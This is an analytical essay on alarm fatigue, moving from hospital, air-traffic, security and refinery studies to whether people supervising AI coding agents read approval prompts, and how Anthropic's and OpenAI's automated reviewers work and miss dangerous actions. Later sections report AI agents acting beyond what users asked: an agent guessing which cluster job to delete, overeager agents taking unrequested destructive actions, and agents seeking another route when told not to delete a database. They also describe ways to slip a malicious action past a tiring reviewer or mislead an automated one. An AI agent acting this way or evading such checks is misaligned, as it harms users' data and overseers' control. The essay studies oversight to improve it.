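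### How nurses respond

When Bonafide and colleagues began their work, they noted that there was little empirical evidence of alarm fatigue in hospitals. Counting alarms doesn't show how people respond to them, and Drew and colleagues had not measured responses. Bonafide's group therefore used video to time how long nurses took to reach the bedside. The more non-actionable alarms a nurse had received for the same patient in the previous two hours, the slower the response.

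Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would other things. Suppose a toddler keeps pulling at the sensor on her toe. Her monitor has sounded 30 times in two hours, and the nurse has found her well every time. When it sounds again, he finishes preparing another child's medicine before going to her room. He may have stopped taking the alarm seriously because of the previous 30, which would be alarm fatigue. He may simply have been busy, since a restless child needs more care as well as setting off more alarms. Or he may have seen the trace on a corridor screen and recognised a slipped sensor. In that case he did respond to the alarm, but a camera in the child's room would record only a delay.

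The Bonafide (2015) study could not separate these explanations. It was exploratory, and its sample was too small for a statistical model with several factors. Even with a large sample, researchers could not account for a nurse's judgement without knowing what the nurse knew when the alarm sounded. A better test would randomly vary the number of alarms without changing the patients or the workload, and measure responses to the alarms that needed action.

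The 2017 study had more data, with 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 patients at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The researchers used a model with several factors to analyse response times while the nurse was outside the room. Half of all alarms went unanswered for more than ten minutes. But nurses reached the critical ones in about a minute on average, HealthDay reported. This difference suggests that alarm fatigue had not made the nurses indifferent to alarms in general.

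Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* lists the conditions in which nurses responded fastest:

- They were early in their shift.
- They had less than a year's experience.
- They had only one patient.
- They had already responded to an alarm that needed intervention.
- The alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm.

Some of these findings fit alarm fatigue, but none proves it. Nurses late in a shift have heard more alarms, but they are also more tired. Experienced nurses may have become dulled to alarms, or they may be better at recognising one that can wait. The effect of having one patient suggests that workload matters. Nurses may respond faster after an alarm that turned out to matter because they have learned that alarms are worth answering and so discount them less, but it could equally be because they now know that a child is seriously ill.

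*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) examined which alarms nurses choose to answer in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns, where every baby had a private room. Nurses carried handheld devices that received all critical alarms. Cameras took a picture of each doorway every five seconds, and the researchers counted a response if a nurse entered within 90 seconds. Over 2,369 hours, ten babies generated 5,967 critical alarms.

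When an alarm that the manufacturer classes as critical sounded and no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds only 26% of the time. Most alarms were over before anyone could have reached the room. Half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted ten seconds or less, and half of the slow-heartbeat alarms lasted six seconds or less, while the nurses who did come took a median of 55 seconds.

The nurses responded more to some alarms than to others. The odds of a response were 47% higher for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen, and 65% lower for a ventilator (breathing machine) alarm. The odds rose by 15% with every additional 20 seconds of alarm. Nurses also responded more readily to babies with acute problems, such as a blood infection, than to babies with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen often dips and recovers.

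The number of alarms for each baby poorly predicted how often nurses responded to them. The baby with the fewest alarms, 75 in 126 hours, had the lowest response rate, and one with 1,284 alarms had twice that rate. Ten babies are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results suggest that alarm volume alone does not explain how often nurses respond.

In a questionnaire, most of the 56 nurses from the same unit said critical alarms were relevant, but only 23% said they went straight to the room. They first checked the handheld device, then considered the heart or oxygen trace and what they knew about the baby. They did not feel they received more alarms than they could handle. Joshi and colleagues' cameras could not record this checking, so "no response" in their data means only that nobody entered the room.

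Other observers have also found that nurses sort alarms. Lu and colleagues cite average response times of about eight minutes for valid alarms and up to 14 minutes for false ones, a gap that could exist only if nurses can often tell the two apart. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) found that nurses used clinical details and context to decide what to do, and that few of their responses led to any treatment.

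Some researchers judge these decisions more harshly. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that nurses initially dealt with 61.1% of alarms "ineffectively", which included silencing, delaying or ignoring an alarm without investigating its cause. Such a response is worrying if the nurse didn't know what caused the alarm, but the definition also covers a nurse who correctly ignores repeated alarms from a slipped sensor.

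Surveys add little to this, because they record how nurses feel. Ali and Alharbi (2024), in *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, surveyed 216 nurses in Saudi Arabia, and 56% said false alarms had reduced their trust. Average fatigue scores rose from 27.6 among nurses who reported that fewer than 30% of alarms were non-actionable to 35.4 among those who reported more than 70%. However, the nurses themselves reported both their fatigue and the share of non-actionable alarms, and those who were fed up with alarms may have overestimated that share. A survey of 70 German nurses, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, found no significant difference in fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If exposure drives fatigue, the first group should have scored higher, although a sample of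 that size could easily miss a modest effect.

### Busy doctors and repeated reminders

Medical records software raises another kind of alarm. When a doctor opens a patient's file, a box may appear reminding the doctor that the patient is due for a vaccine or blood test. When the doctor prescribes a drug, another box may warn that it interacts with something the patient already takes. The software logs every box and how the doctor responded, so researchers can study far more decisions than they could film.

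Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used such logs to test two explanations for why clinicians dismiss these messages. One is overload, meaning clinicians have too much work or too many uninformative messages to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, which is close to what the previous section called habituation. The data covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of New York clinics over three and a half years, with 1.27 million care reminders and 326,000 drug warnings.

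Clinicians who received more reminders per appointment accepted a smaller share of them. Those above the median of 3.2 reminders per appointment accepted 15.8%, while the others accepted 26.7%. After adjustment for other factors, each additional reminder per appointment was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. The amount of work had no detectable effect, as clinicians with more patients or more appointments a year accepted reminders about as often as their colleagues did.

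The 30% drop in acceptance may mean that clinicians do a fixed amount per appointment, rather than that they pay less attention. For example, a doctor who accepts 20% of reminders at three per appointment accepts 0.6 per appointment on average, and one who accepts 14% at four per appointment accepts 0.56, which is almost the same. This would fit a clinician who has time for one extra task in about every second appointment, however many the computer suggests. But the figures compare different clinicians, so they can't show what would happen if the same doctor began to receive more reminders.

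Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated one the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats of this kind. If a clinician dismissed a reminder the first time, the chance of dismissing it again was 88%, compared with 99.9% for drug warnings. These clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings overall, which left almost no room for acceptance to fall, so the clearer results all concern care reminders.

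If clinicians become desensitised to reminders, they should respond to a new one most often at first and less often over time. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found that pattern in only one, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. This is weak evidence against desensitisation, because the clinicians already received a median of more than 4,000 reminders a year and may have become used to them long before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response to messages about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

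General busyness is a less likely explanation for this study's results than for nurses' response times, but the study doesn't rule it out, because yearly appointment totals don't show how busy a doctor was when a reminder appeared. The researchers also didn't check whether each dismissal was a mistake. A doctor is right to dismiss a reminder for a test that the patient has already discussed and refused.

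### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers work with a conflict alert, which warns them when a computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close. The computer extends each aircraft's current path and can't account for a pilot who is about to level off or turn, so it gives false alerts, which should produce alarm fatigue. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined flight records around 495 alerts from American control centres. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, with rates at individual centres ranging from 28% to 58%.

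Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off.

This is probably because the controllers were watching the aircraft themselves. Keeping aircraft apart is a controller's main task, and the radar screen shows each one's position, height and direction. A controller who has already seen a conflict doesn't need to decide whether to believe the alert. This matches the laboratory finding that people ignore far fewer alarms when they can check the data behind them. The exceptions also support this explanation. When two flight paths were hard to picture, controllers relied more on the system to notice the conflict and were less likely to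 act on its alerts.

A second possible reason is that the alerts were fairly accurate. More than half were true, compared with about one in nine of the heart-rhythm alarms in San Francisco. That share is also above the level at which slow reactions outnumbered fast ones in the laboratory. The records can't show whether controllers would have stayed as responsive if 90% of the alerts had been false.

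### Security analysts

Companies and governments employ security analysts to watch for attacks on their computer networks. Software raises an alarm when it detects something suspicious, such as an unusual login, and an analyst decides whether to investigate. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 practitioners in security operations centres and interviews with 21. The 99% in the title is the practitioners' impression, as the researchers did not count alarms.

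The practitioners attributed many of these "false positives" to what the researchers call benign triggers, where the software correctly detects the behaviour it was set to flag, but that behaviour has a legitimate explanation. For example, an administrator who logs in at three in the morning to install an update may look exactly like an intruder. Like most of the alarms on the children's ward, these are true but non-actionable, so a more accurate detector won't remove them. To dismiss the administrator's alarm, the analyst has to know that an update was due that night, or the software needs a record of it.

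A security analyst is less able than an air traffic controller to check an alarm independently. The evidence is in logs, and finding out whether a login was legitimate may mean searching several systems or asking the administrator. Real attackers also try to look like ordinary users. Both problems make it riskier to dismiss an alarm because it resembles many earlier ones.

*Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres* (Tariq et al., 2025) reviews research on the causes of alert fatigue and possible technical solutions. Interviews and reviews can explain why analysts distrust their tools, but they can't show how often that distrust leads an analyst to miss an attack. Measuring that would require placing known attacks among ordinary alarms and checking which ones analysts find.

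### An alarm flood at a refinery

Writers on alarm fatigue often cite the explosion at Milford Haven as an example, although what happened there was different. The safety regulator HSE published its official findings in *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* (1997). On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the refinery's power supply and upset its processes. As operators tried to restore production, a valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid could not leave one vessel, and the excess eventually reached the flare system, which burns off waste gas. About five hours after the storm, a pipe in that system broke and released around 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded. Twenty-six people were injured, none seriously.

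In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every two or three seconds. That isn't enough time to read an alarm, let alone work out its cause and respond. Too many had a high priority, so the ranking did little to help the operators tell which ones mattered.

A plant in serious trouble produces many true alarms at once, as one fault upsets the next piece of equipment. The operators missed important alarms because there were too many to handle, which can happen even when operators trust every alarm. Better detectors would not have helped much, since most of the alarms came from real disturbances.

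The operators also had no equivalent of the controllers' radar picture. HSE found that their screens lacked an overview of the process that would have helped them see what was going wrong. A simple comparison of the liquid entering and leaving the vessel would have exposed the shut valve. The main evidence they had about the valve was an indicator with the wrong reading, and this fault raised no alarm while hundreds of others did.

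### What the field studies agree on, and why harm is hard to count

In the hospital and air traffic studies, people sort alarms using other information and respond quickly to many of the serious ones. The studies also found that alarms that repeat without new information get the weakest response. They don't show that a large number of alarms alone is enough to make skilled staff miss a real emergency. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers lack evidence on how closely alarm load and fatigue are related, and have no agreed way to measure fatigue.

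Yet people have died after alarms went unanswered. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose death at a prestigious American hospital became national news in 2010. The monitor had raised several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but none of the staff on duty remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded from this that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. That is plausible, but nurses might also not remember an alarm because they were out of earshot or dealing with another emergency. If investigators treat every unanswered alarm as evidence of alarm fatigue, the number of cases will depend on how often they use the label.

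In a 2013 warning, the Joint Commission counted 98 alarm-related events in American hospitals between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths. Hospitals reported these voluntarily, so the true number was probably much higher. The total also included problems other than alarm fatigue, such as alarms that someone had switched off or set wrongly.

Even a complete list of deaths wouldn't show how many a faster response would have prevented. The 12 long episodes of ventricular tachycardia in San Francisco occurred in six patients, five of whom died. Three had asked not to be resuscitated, and the other two died despite full attempts to revive them. An unanswered alarm before any of these deaths would have looked like a cause, whether or not a response would have saved the patient.

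Direct observation avoids some of these problems, but critical alarms are too rare for it to capture many. The Philadelphia researchers recorded one for every 11 hours of video. *Acceptability, feasibility, and cost of using video to evaluate alarm fatigue* (MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues, 2017) examined such studies, and Joshi and colleagues cite their cost as more than $300 per hour of video. At those rates, filming 1,000 critical alarms would take about 11,000 hours and cost over $3 million. If nurses missed 1% of them, the researchers would have ten missed alarms to study.

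## Do people who supervise AI agents read what they approve?

People who supervise AI agents probably don't read what they approve very carefully. In a test with 1,053 people, about six in seven approved a clearly dangerous command that appeared among ordinary ones. The test recorded only their clicks, though, so some may have read the command and misjudged it. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents and now offer an automated reviewer to do most of the approving.

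### Approval rates and standing permissions

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Users reject the agent's plans for whole tasks much more often, 39% of the time according to Anthropic.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. That may be right, but the rate alone doesn't prove it. If one command in 100 deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which isn't subject to boredom, approves 99.1% of the requests it receives. The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't settle the question either, since users may have become less careful or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands.

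The contrast with plans is better evidence because it shows that users don't agree to everything the agent proposes. But people reject plans for many reasons. A developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different software library. Plans are also written in ordinary language and come up only occasionally, whereas Anthropic estimates that permission prompts require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

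Users' settings tell us more. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic gives a figure of 5% for rules that allow any command at all, and another 43% for rules that allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The two are nearly equivalent, because a Python script can delete a folder as easily as a shell command can. (Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who writes a rule writes a very broad one. Otherwise, about half do.)

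Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command that began with the word "python". One had permanently approved a command that starts a second agent with no restrictions.

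Once someone grants a standing permission, nobody reads the commands it covers, even if one is dangerous. Standing permissions also make the 97% harder to explain away, because people who have already exempted routine commands should see a riskier mix in the remaining prompts and so refuse more of them.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested directly whether people notice a dangerous command by showing them one. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

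Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. The vendor recorded each tester's decision, and Anthropic compared it to how its automated reviewer handled the same command.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. The other cells of the table follow by subtraction.

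| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, using both people and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the 89.0% for the reviewer alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the reviewer probably looked harmless to people too.

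Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Alarm fatigue would produce the testers' decline, but it explains few of the misses. If testers had kept refusing at the early rate, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, so the decline accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 approvals, or 4%.

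Some testers may already have had the habit of clicking through prompts, having done so thousands of times in their normal work. The decline is also open to question, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment for the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached their 50th prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Claude Code users refuse about 3% of ordinary prompts in everyday use, which gives a rough baseline for estimating how many testers were reading. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, then early in a session they were between five and six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one, so some of them must have been reading. After 50 prompts they were less than twice as likely, so they were barely distinguishing between the two.

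The low rate at the start is still surprising. The students in the phone experiment began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps, but they had learned beforehand which permissions to refuse. The coding testers had no such guidance. Many may not have recognised the command as dangerous, and others may have assumed that the agent wouldn't propose anything harmful, which is automation bias. We can't tell from a click whether a tester approved the command for one of these reasons or without reading it. It would help to record how long each prompt stayed on the screen, and to ask testers straight afterwards what they had approved.

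### How much weight the test can bear

The testers in the study were not risking their own work, so they lacked the strong reason to stop and think that a developer has when a command would erase six months of hers. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual, but it may also have made them hurry to finish.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the reviewer refused safe commands, which is a more serious gap because a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100% on this test. The low rate of wrongful refusals in Anthropic's March account comes from a separate evaluation on its own employees' work, so it can't be used alongside the 89%.

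Anthropic also doesn't say who wrote the dangerous commands or how many different ones there were. If the writers knew the reviewer's rules, they may have chosen commands that the rules cover well. If the vendor reused a few commands, the 89% would depend heavily on which ones those were, even though the study had a large sample of people.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made the automated reviewer the default. The company benefits commercially when its agent can work longer without stopping, so it had a reason to want this result.

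None of this seems likely to reverse a gap of 75 percentage points, but it does make 13.6% a poor estimate for developers working on their own code, who could do much better. An independent repeat with such developers would be more useful than a larger version of the same test, and it should include some people who review actions carefully. In March, Anthropic conceded that for anyone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression".

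### How the automated reviewer decides

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent take actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, without review. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder without review, because the developer can inspect and undo those later. It reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

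The reviewer has a fixed set of instructions and more than 20 rules about what to block. The rules cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, running code from untrusted sources, and bypassing checks on shared systems. The reviewer also has to judge whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorise any action.

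An incident in Anthropic's log shows why authorisation matters. A user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer cluster. The agent searched for jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Deleting a job is routine, but this attempt was dangerous because the agent had guessed which job the user meant and could have deleted someone else's.

The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something, and the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. As a result, the reviewer sometimes lacks information it needs. If the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123", the reviewer can't check whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. When Anthropic included the missing text,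 the reviewer got worse at catching dangerous actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the reviewer caught more dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. The person usually isn't notified. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person, or stops if it is running without anyone to ask.

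Many false alarms from the reviewer are tolerable because the agent handles the blocks. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the March error rates imply that about five in six blocks are wrong. A person who received those blocks as alarms would soon take them less seriously, but the agent only has to retry once after each. It is uncertain how well people handle the prompts they get after repeated blocks. These prompts are rare and more likely to matter than most, so people may read them more closely, but Anthropic has published no test of that.

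The reviewer misses a fair number of dangerous actions.

| Test of the reviewer | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by overeager agents, 52 cases (March) | 17% | – |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, 1,000 cases (March) | 5.7% | – |
| Real actions by Anthropic staff's agents, 10,000 cases (March) | – | 0.4% |
| Commands in the tester study, 1,053 cases (August) | 11% | Not reported |

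The drop in the miss rate from 17% in March to 11% in August doesn't show that the reviewer improved. The March test had only 52 cases, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and the two tests used different kinds of action. In red-teaming, where testers play the attacker, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. In a separate evaluation, no attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode.

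In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the reviewer took that as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

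### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared what happened in real use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model then graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database.

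Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic checked.

This comparison has a selection problem, although it looks like the most important result because it concerns actual damage. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the two modes may produce flags at different rates. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of which did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the risk was identical. Auto mode could plausibly produce more flags. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old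 default, and a longer run gives the agent more chances to do something that looks suspicious. It also gives the agent more chances to do real harm, so the bias could go in either direction.

The choice of mode is a second problem, and the direction of its bias is clearer. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto whom Vorwerck interviewed, uses auto mode for most things but checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more production-level harm because more of them involve production systems, and they would look worse even if people reviewed every action perfectly.

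In August, Anthropic changed the default to auto mode, which switched people who had never chosen a mode. Anthropic could get a cleaner answer by comparing serious harm per session in that group before and after the switch, because this would remove most of the bias that comes from people choosing their own mode.

### OpenAI's counterpart

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can read files, edit one designated folder and run local commands, but can't reach the internet. It needs approval only for actions outside these limits. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a mode called Auto-review, in which a second agent handles the approval requests.

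Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, so people had to deal with only three requests. OpenAI estimates that auto-review reduces interruptions overall by a factor of about 200.

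Most of the reduction in review comes from the sandbox, which involves no judgement. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the feature, likewise advises that if too many mundane actions need review, users should adjust the boundary so that those actions no longer cross it, rather than train the reviewer to approve them. This is alarm rationalisation, and a later section covers how well it works.

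| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, unless a narrow rule allows them | Only those that would cross the sandbox boundary |
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages and proposed actions | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| When repeated blocks stop the agent | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
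| Dangerous actions caught | 83% of 52 real cases, 89% in the tester study | 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour |

The two companies' figures in the last row can't be compared directly, because the companies used different test cases. OpenAI used artificial ones, since real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure. Auto-review denied 99.3% of artificial attacks that tried to hijack the agent with planted instructions, excluding those that deleted or tampered with data, and 90.2% when those were included. Trębacz and colleagues say the extra misses were mostly actions too minor to block.

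To check that Auto-review wouldn't obstruct people, OpenAI ran it on requests that users had already approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This test treats the users' approvals as correct. If people often approve without reading, as the tester study suggests, some of the 0.9% that Auto-review denied may have been dangerous actions that users had missed, and some of the 99.1% may have been users' mistakes that it repeated. OpenAI has published no equivalent of Anthropic's comparison with human reviewers.

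The override in Codex is worth copying. A user who disagrees with a denial can pick that action from a list and approve it for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action, so it is much narrower than a rule that allows every command beginning with "python". The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can deny it again.

OpenAI also reports that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have denied, and that an agent that does harm inside the sandbox never triggers a review. Checks after the event can catch some of these failures. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes another AI agent that investigates alerts about unusual behaviour by Codex. It compares the user's original request with what Codex did and passes its analysis to the security team.

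### Which reviewer people get by default

When Anthropic launched auto mode, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the default as asking before every file change and shell command. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for people who had already chosen something else. Large organisations and people who used Claude through other cloud companies still had to opt in. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the following week auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same three plans, and that administrators of Enterprise accounts would get an email before the change reached them.

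In OpenAI's April account, Codex still asked a person at the sandbox boundary by default, and Auto-review was optional. Codex had also offered a stricter policy that prompted for every command that changed anything, even if the sandbox already restricted it. OpenAI retired that policy in August, according to an independent blog post, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026). Both companies have therefore moved away from asking about everything.

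### A model of a reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows how asking a reviewer to approve everything can stop being the safe choice when the reviewer gets tired, even if a missed disaster is far worse than an unnecessary prompt.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take and labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or a block. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored at or above a threshold went to a simulated human reviewer, and the rest ran unchecked.

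The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity *C*. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with every review, until it reaches a floor of 20%. For the *n*th review, the reliability *r* is:

r = 1 for n ≤ C

r = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (n − C) for n > C

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. If the reviewer sees all 125 actions, nearly half come after the catch rate has fallen to 20%. If the reviewer sees only 80, just 16 do. The 45 actions that skip review include some dangerous ones, but the reviewer catches more of the dangerous ones among the remaining 80.

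| Capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best setting | Dangerous actions that get through | Dangerous actions that get through if everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer is less safe than sending 64% of them, because it lets 57% of the dangerous actions through instead of 42%.

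Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, including the reviewer's capacity, rate of decline and floor. The reviewer never recovers, even overnight. Turan acknowledges that the result is a consequence of the assumed curve. The actions are also deliberately hard cases, and one person labelled them. Turan had a language model label the same actions, first as a cautious reviewer and then as a pragmatic one. The cautious version called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic version 87. People might differ as much, in which case the share of "dangerous" actions that get through depends on whose labels are used.

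The model assumes that reviewers start out perfect, and of its assumptions, this one fits worst with the tester study, where testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If fresh reviewers let five in six dangerous commands through, showing them fewer prompts can't help much. The model is useful for showing the direction of the effect in reviewers who begin by paying attention, but it gives no reason to expect that a company can fix inattentive approval just by cutting the number of prompts.

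The same simulation shows how an attacker could exploit a tiring reviewer by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. Under a policy that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. Under a policy that sends 26%, the attack begins to work only at about 100 harmless actions. Real attackers would need to know only that reviewers get worse as volume grows, not exactly how quickly.

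### What to do about human approval

One response is to make people think harder before they approve. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision needs. They propose that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation and, at high-stakes moments, answer an on-screen question such as what assumption the approval rests on. They also suggest letting the agent finish a unit of work and present the changes together, so that reviewers can judge related actions as a whole.

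Reviewers who have to write a reason can't approve by reflex, at least at first, but if every prompt asked for one, people would probably soon paste in "looks fine". The three researchers limit these questions to important moments, so something must identify those moments in advance, and any detector will miss some. They also acknowledge that people tend to dislike tools that stop them relying on AI too much. Their position paper draws mainly on studies of other kinds of automation, so it is unknown whether written reasons would have helped Anthropic's testers.

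Another of their proposals, which is easier to check, is that organisations plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic did this once per person in its study. Regular tests would show an employer when a reviewer had stopped reading, and a missed error could trigger a break or a change of task. The researchers warn that this is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff instead of helping them.

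Amazon's security leadership would rely less on human approval. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports the view of Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and quite soon a poor one. He compares them with emergency nurses who answer every alarm on their first day and eventually miss a real emergency. The hospital evidence suggests that nurses do better than that, since those in Philadelphia reached critical alarms quickly. His description fits the coding testers better, although most of them did a poor job from the beginning.

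Amazon gives each agent its own identity, so that the logs show which agent acted and on whose behalf. The person who deployed the agent stays responsible for what it does, including steps they did not approve. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, and each agent has a limit on what it may ever access. Brandwine has found that agents behave much better when they are told why an action is off limits. An agent told only that it may not delete a database looks for another way to delete it.

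Responsibility gives people a reason to set their agents up carefully, but it doesn't restore a deleted database, so limits on access have to prevent such damage. Amazon's argument is therefore strongest where people can write rules against the dangerous actions in advance, and weaker where an ordinary action is dangerous only in context, like cancelling the wrong person's job.

Others take a middle position and would keep human approval for actions that are hard to undo. Singapore's guidance on AI agents says organisations should require it for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and wherever the user has asked for it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Some of its customers also review their agents' messages. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who reviews his agent's comments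 on colleagues' code before they are posted, and a manager at Garner Health who doesn't let his agent send emails or chat messages without approval.

This seems to me the most sensible of the three, but the tester study poses a problem for it. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so this policy would leave them to people, and the testers approved most of them. In the policy's defence, the testers met those commands without warning in a stream of routine prompts. A person who gets two requests a week, each with an explanation of what can't be undone, is in a different position. Kunsman also knows when he is about to touch a live system, and changes how he works before the first prompt appears. Both arguments are plausible, and repeating the study with rare, clearly marked prompts would test them.

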